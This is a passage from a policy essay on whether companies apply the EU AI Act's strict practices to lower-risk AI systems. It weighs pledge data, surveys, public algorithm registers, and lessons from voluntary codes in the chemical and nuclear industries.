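The pledgers are also far from typical. About 69% are in software, IT services, cloud computing or telecoms. They include certification bodies such as BSI, DEKRA and DNV, and sellers of governance software such as Credo AI and Saidot, all of which stand to earn money when other companies take the Act seriously. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have signed, while Apple, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic have not. Workday, Beamery and Bullhorn, which sell recruitment software, have also signed and would be good companies to study, because each probably has lower-risk products alongside its hiring tools.

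The pact could still help strict practices spread. The European Commission reports that larger companies shared tools and expertise with start-ups, and that exchanges with peers often inspired companies to do more than they had planned. A start-up that gets a free risk assessment template from a large software company might well use it for everything it makes. However, companies that made pledges also told the Commission about their compliance costs, and this feedback contributed to the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties.

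### What surveys ask

The headline figures from IAPP, ISACA and the CNIL cover whether an organisation has a policy, a committee or a training programme. A company can have all three and still apply no safeguards to a lower-risk system such as a text summariser. Surveys could settle much of the question by asking companies which safeguards they apply to which systems, but most don't.

A question in McKinsey's 2025 survey on the state of AI is more useful, because it is about what organisations do. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees reviewed a fifth of it or less. Most everyday uses of generative AI are lower-risk under the Act, so these answers are a rough measure of human oversight beyond the high-risk category, and they suggest that it varies widely between organisations.

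This doesn't mean that the AI Act caused the checking. McKinsey ran the survey worldwide in July 2024, before the Act entered into force, and companies have obvious reasons of their own to check a letter before sending it to a customer. Respondents were also describing what their colleagues do, which managers often don't know. The figure is best used as a baseline for later surveys.

Organisations probably overstate how responsibly they use AI when they report on themselves. For Australia's *Responsible AI Index 2024*, researchers asked businesses whether they were using AI responsibly and then asked about specific practices. About 78% believed they were, but only 29% had the practices to match. The gap depends on which practices the researchers chose to count, and a business with one simple chatbot may not need all of them. Even so, a survey that only includes the general question will greatly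 overstate how common good practice is.

### What public registers contain

Governments publish more about their AI than companies do. The Dutch algorithm register, which the government opened in December 2022, is especially relevant because it accepts lower-risk systems. Public bodies can list high-risk AI systems, other "impactful" algorithms (such as those that affect a decision about a person), and algorithms that fit neither description. An entry explains what the algorithm is for, what data it uses and how people supervise it. A town can therefore document a tool that sorts its incoming email, even though the AI Act sets almost no requirements for such tools.

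But the register is incomplete, because public bodies may choose not to enter a system or may not yet have entered it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on a survey of 70 central government organisations, which together had 433 AI systems, including experiments. Only 5% of the systems, about 22, were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433.

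The second figure is more worrying. An organisation that hasn't assessed a system can't know that it is lower-risk, so some of these systems may lack safeguards without anyone having decided they are harmless. The Court's survey predates most of the Act's duties, and practice may have improved since. It is still a reason not to treat the register's entries as typical, since the officials who publish a full description of an email sorter were probably careful already.

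The US federal inventories cover thousands of ordinary systems, but they can't show whether agencies apply the strict practices for high-impact AI to those systems. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office required agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep humans in charge where appropriate and offer people a way to appeal. The inventory questionnaire mostly omits these subjects for other uses, so an agency that monitors its meeting summariser as closely as its benefits software has no specific place to report it.

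Nobody seems to have checked whether agencies kept any safeguards for the 44 federal uses that Das and colleagues saw leave the top category. The agencies should already have had some in place, and keeping them would take less work than building them from nothing. If the agencies dropped monitoring as soon as they no longer had to report it, monitoring would seem unlikely to spread voluntarily to systems that never had it.

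### The chemical industry's code

The best-studied voluntary code is Responsible Care. The chemical industry started it after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The US trade association adopted the programme a few years later and made it a condition of membership. Members committed to codes of practice on subjects such as pollution prevention, process safety and communication with neighbours. Like the AI Pact in its first year, the programme relied on members to report their own progress.

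*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other American chemical companies, using the toxic emissions data that factories must report to a public inventory. Emissions fell across the industry, so a member could show progress in its annual report. But members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Members had also tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business.

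King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. The association didn't punish members that fell behind, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. This makes joining most attractive to companies that need a better reputation. The comparison has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, and the members might have done even worse without the programme. Non-members may also have copied some of its practices, which would hide a real effect.

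In two later studies, both published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. The first found that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. The second found that membership cut the number of accidents by more than two thirds. The code therefore appears to have reduced accidents but not pollution, with the same weak enforcement in both cases.

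One likely reason is who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so a manager who learns a better safety procedure from the code has good reason to use it. Emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. If AI codes work the same way, one for meeting summarisers could do quite well at reducing security problems and invented decisions, which annoy paying customers. It would do much less for a participant whose accent the tool handles badly and who has no say in which tool the employer buys.

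### Offices, policies and their effects

Companies can also adopt the visible parts of a rule and leave the rest. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination but didn't define it precisely or tell employers what procedures to have. In a 1992 article based on a survey of 346 organisations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how employers created anti-discrimination offices and written rules in response. These spread widely, partly because they showed regulators, courts and employees that the organisation was responding to the law.

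Edelman called such measures symbolic structures, though she did not mean that they were always ineffective. An office with a determined head could change who got hired, but from the outside it looked the same as one that had existed for years without affecting a single decision. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly treated the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

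The employers had a legal duty not to discriminate but chose their own procedures, and in that respect they closely resemble a company deciding what to do about its summariser. An AI ethics board or a responsible AI policy is as easy to display as those procedures were. If a court accepted a technical file as proof of care without asking whether anyone had tested the summariser on drug names, companies would learn to write files without doing the tests.

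Some of the structures worked better than others. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a person or committee responsible for the results did more, and made the other measures more effective. For lower-risk AI, this suggests that AI literacy courses, which seem to be the most popular measure among pledgers, may change less than making one employee responsible for keeping the summariser's error rate down.

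### A programme with inspectors

American nuclear operators set up a much stronger voluntary programme in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. No law requires them to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but all of them do. Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years, watch how people work and rate the plant. Company heads hear one another's ratings at a private meeting. The industry's own insurer requires membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

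Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes what happened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The federal regulator closed the plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and its top executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Some of this improvement must have come from stricter regulation and better equipment, and the programme's share is unknown. But few people who have studied the programme think it was merely for show.

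The programmes differ mainly in who checks and in who suffers when a member does badly:

| Programme | Who checks the members | What a poor performer risks | Who else has a reason to care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Pact | The members themselves | Nothing in law | Customers, if they notice |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mostly the members themselves | Very little | Neighbours and workers |
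| ISO 14001 | An auditor whom the company pays | Loss of the certificate | Buyers who require the certificate |
| INPO | Visiting teams from the institute and other operators | Pressure from peers, higher premiums | Every other operator, the insurer and the regulator |

Rees's title refers to the situation in the last cell of the table. One serious accident could have closed every reactor in the country, so each operator had a strong interest in the others' safety. Software companies don't share that interest to the same degree. If a rival's summariser invents a redundancy plan, the company with the better product may gain customers. A code for lower-risk AI would therefore need checks from outside the industry more than INPO did, and it is less likely to get them.

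An audit isn't always a useful check, though. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment there, reported in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. An AI certificate has the same weakness as the original system if the provider chooses and pays the auditor, although ISO 14001 seems to have improved conduct despite that weakness.

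Regulators can help even if they don't run the voluntary programme. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. This is discouraging for lower-risk AI. If supervisors visit the company at all, it will be because of its CV tool, and they have no power to ask how well the summariser meets requirements that don't apply to it.

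### What companies would have done anyway

Much of what companies now call AI governance is older than the AI Act. Google and Microsoft, for example, published AI principles in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the Act. Companies have to think about security, data protection and unhappy customers with or without the Act. If a company adopts a policy for all its AI in 2026, the Act may have prompted the policy or only influenced its wording. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are similarly uncertain evidence of the Act's influence, because companies outside the EU obtain them too.

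The AI Pact can't show whether strict rules spread voluntarily, because the companies that sign are likely to be those already interested. To estimate the pact's effect, a researcher would need to know what those companies did before signing, or compare them with similar companies that didn't sign. The literacy pledge is especially hard to interpret because training staff became a legal duty in February 2025. For a company that signed in September 2024, the pledge was voluntary for only about four months.

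The delay in the Digital Omnibus offers a better test, because companies had good reason to plan for the original date until the Commission proposed moving it in late 2025. Suppose the software company had been writing documentation for both its products. If it stopped both when the deadline moved, the Act was probably the reason for both. If it slowed down on the CV tool but carried on with the summariser, it had another reason for the summariser work, perhaps a customer. Budgets and project records would show this, but companies rarely publish either.

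Of the practices that pledgers report, mapping high-risk systems most clearly comes from the Act. A company might train its staff or write an AI policy without any EU law, but it would be very unlikely to sort its software by the headings of Annex III. Mapping could help lower-risk systems a little, because a company has to list them too in order to find the high-risk ones, and the Dutch audit found many systems whose risks nobody had considered. But the company makes the list to find out which systems the strict rules apply to, and so which ones it can exempt from them.
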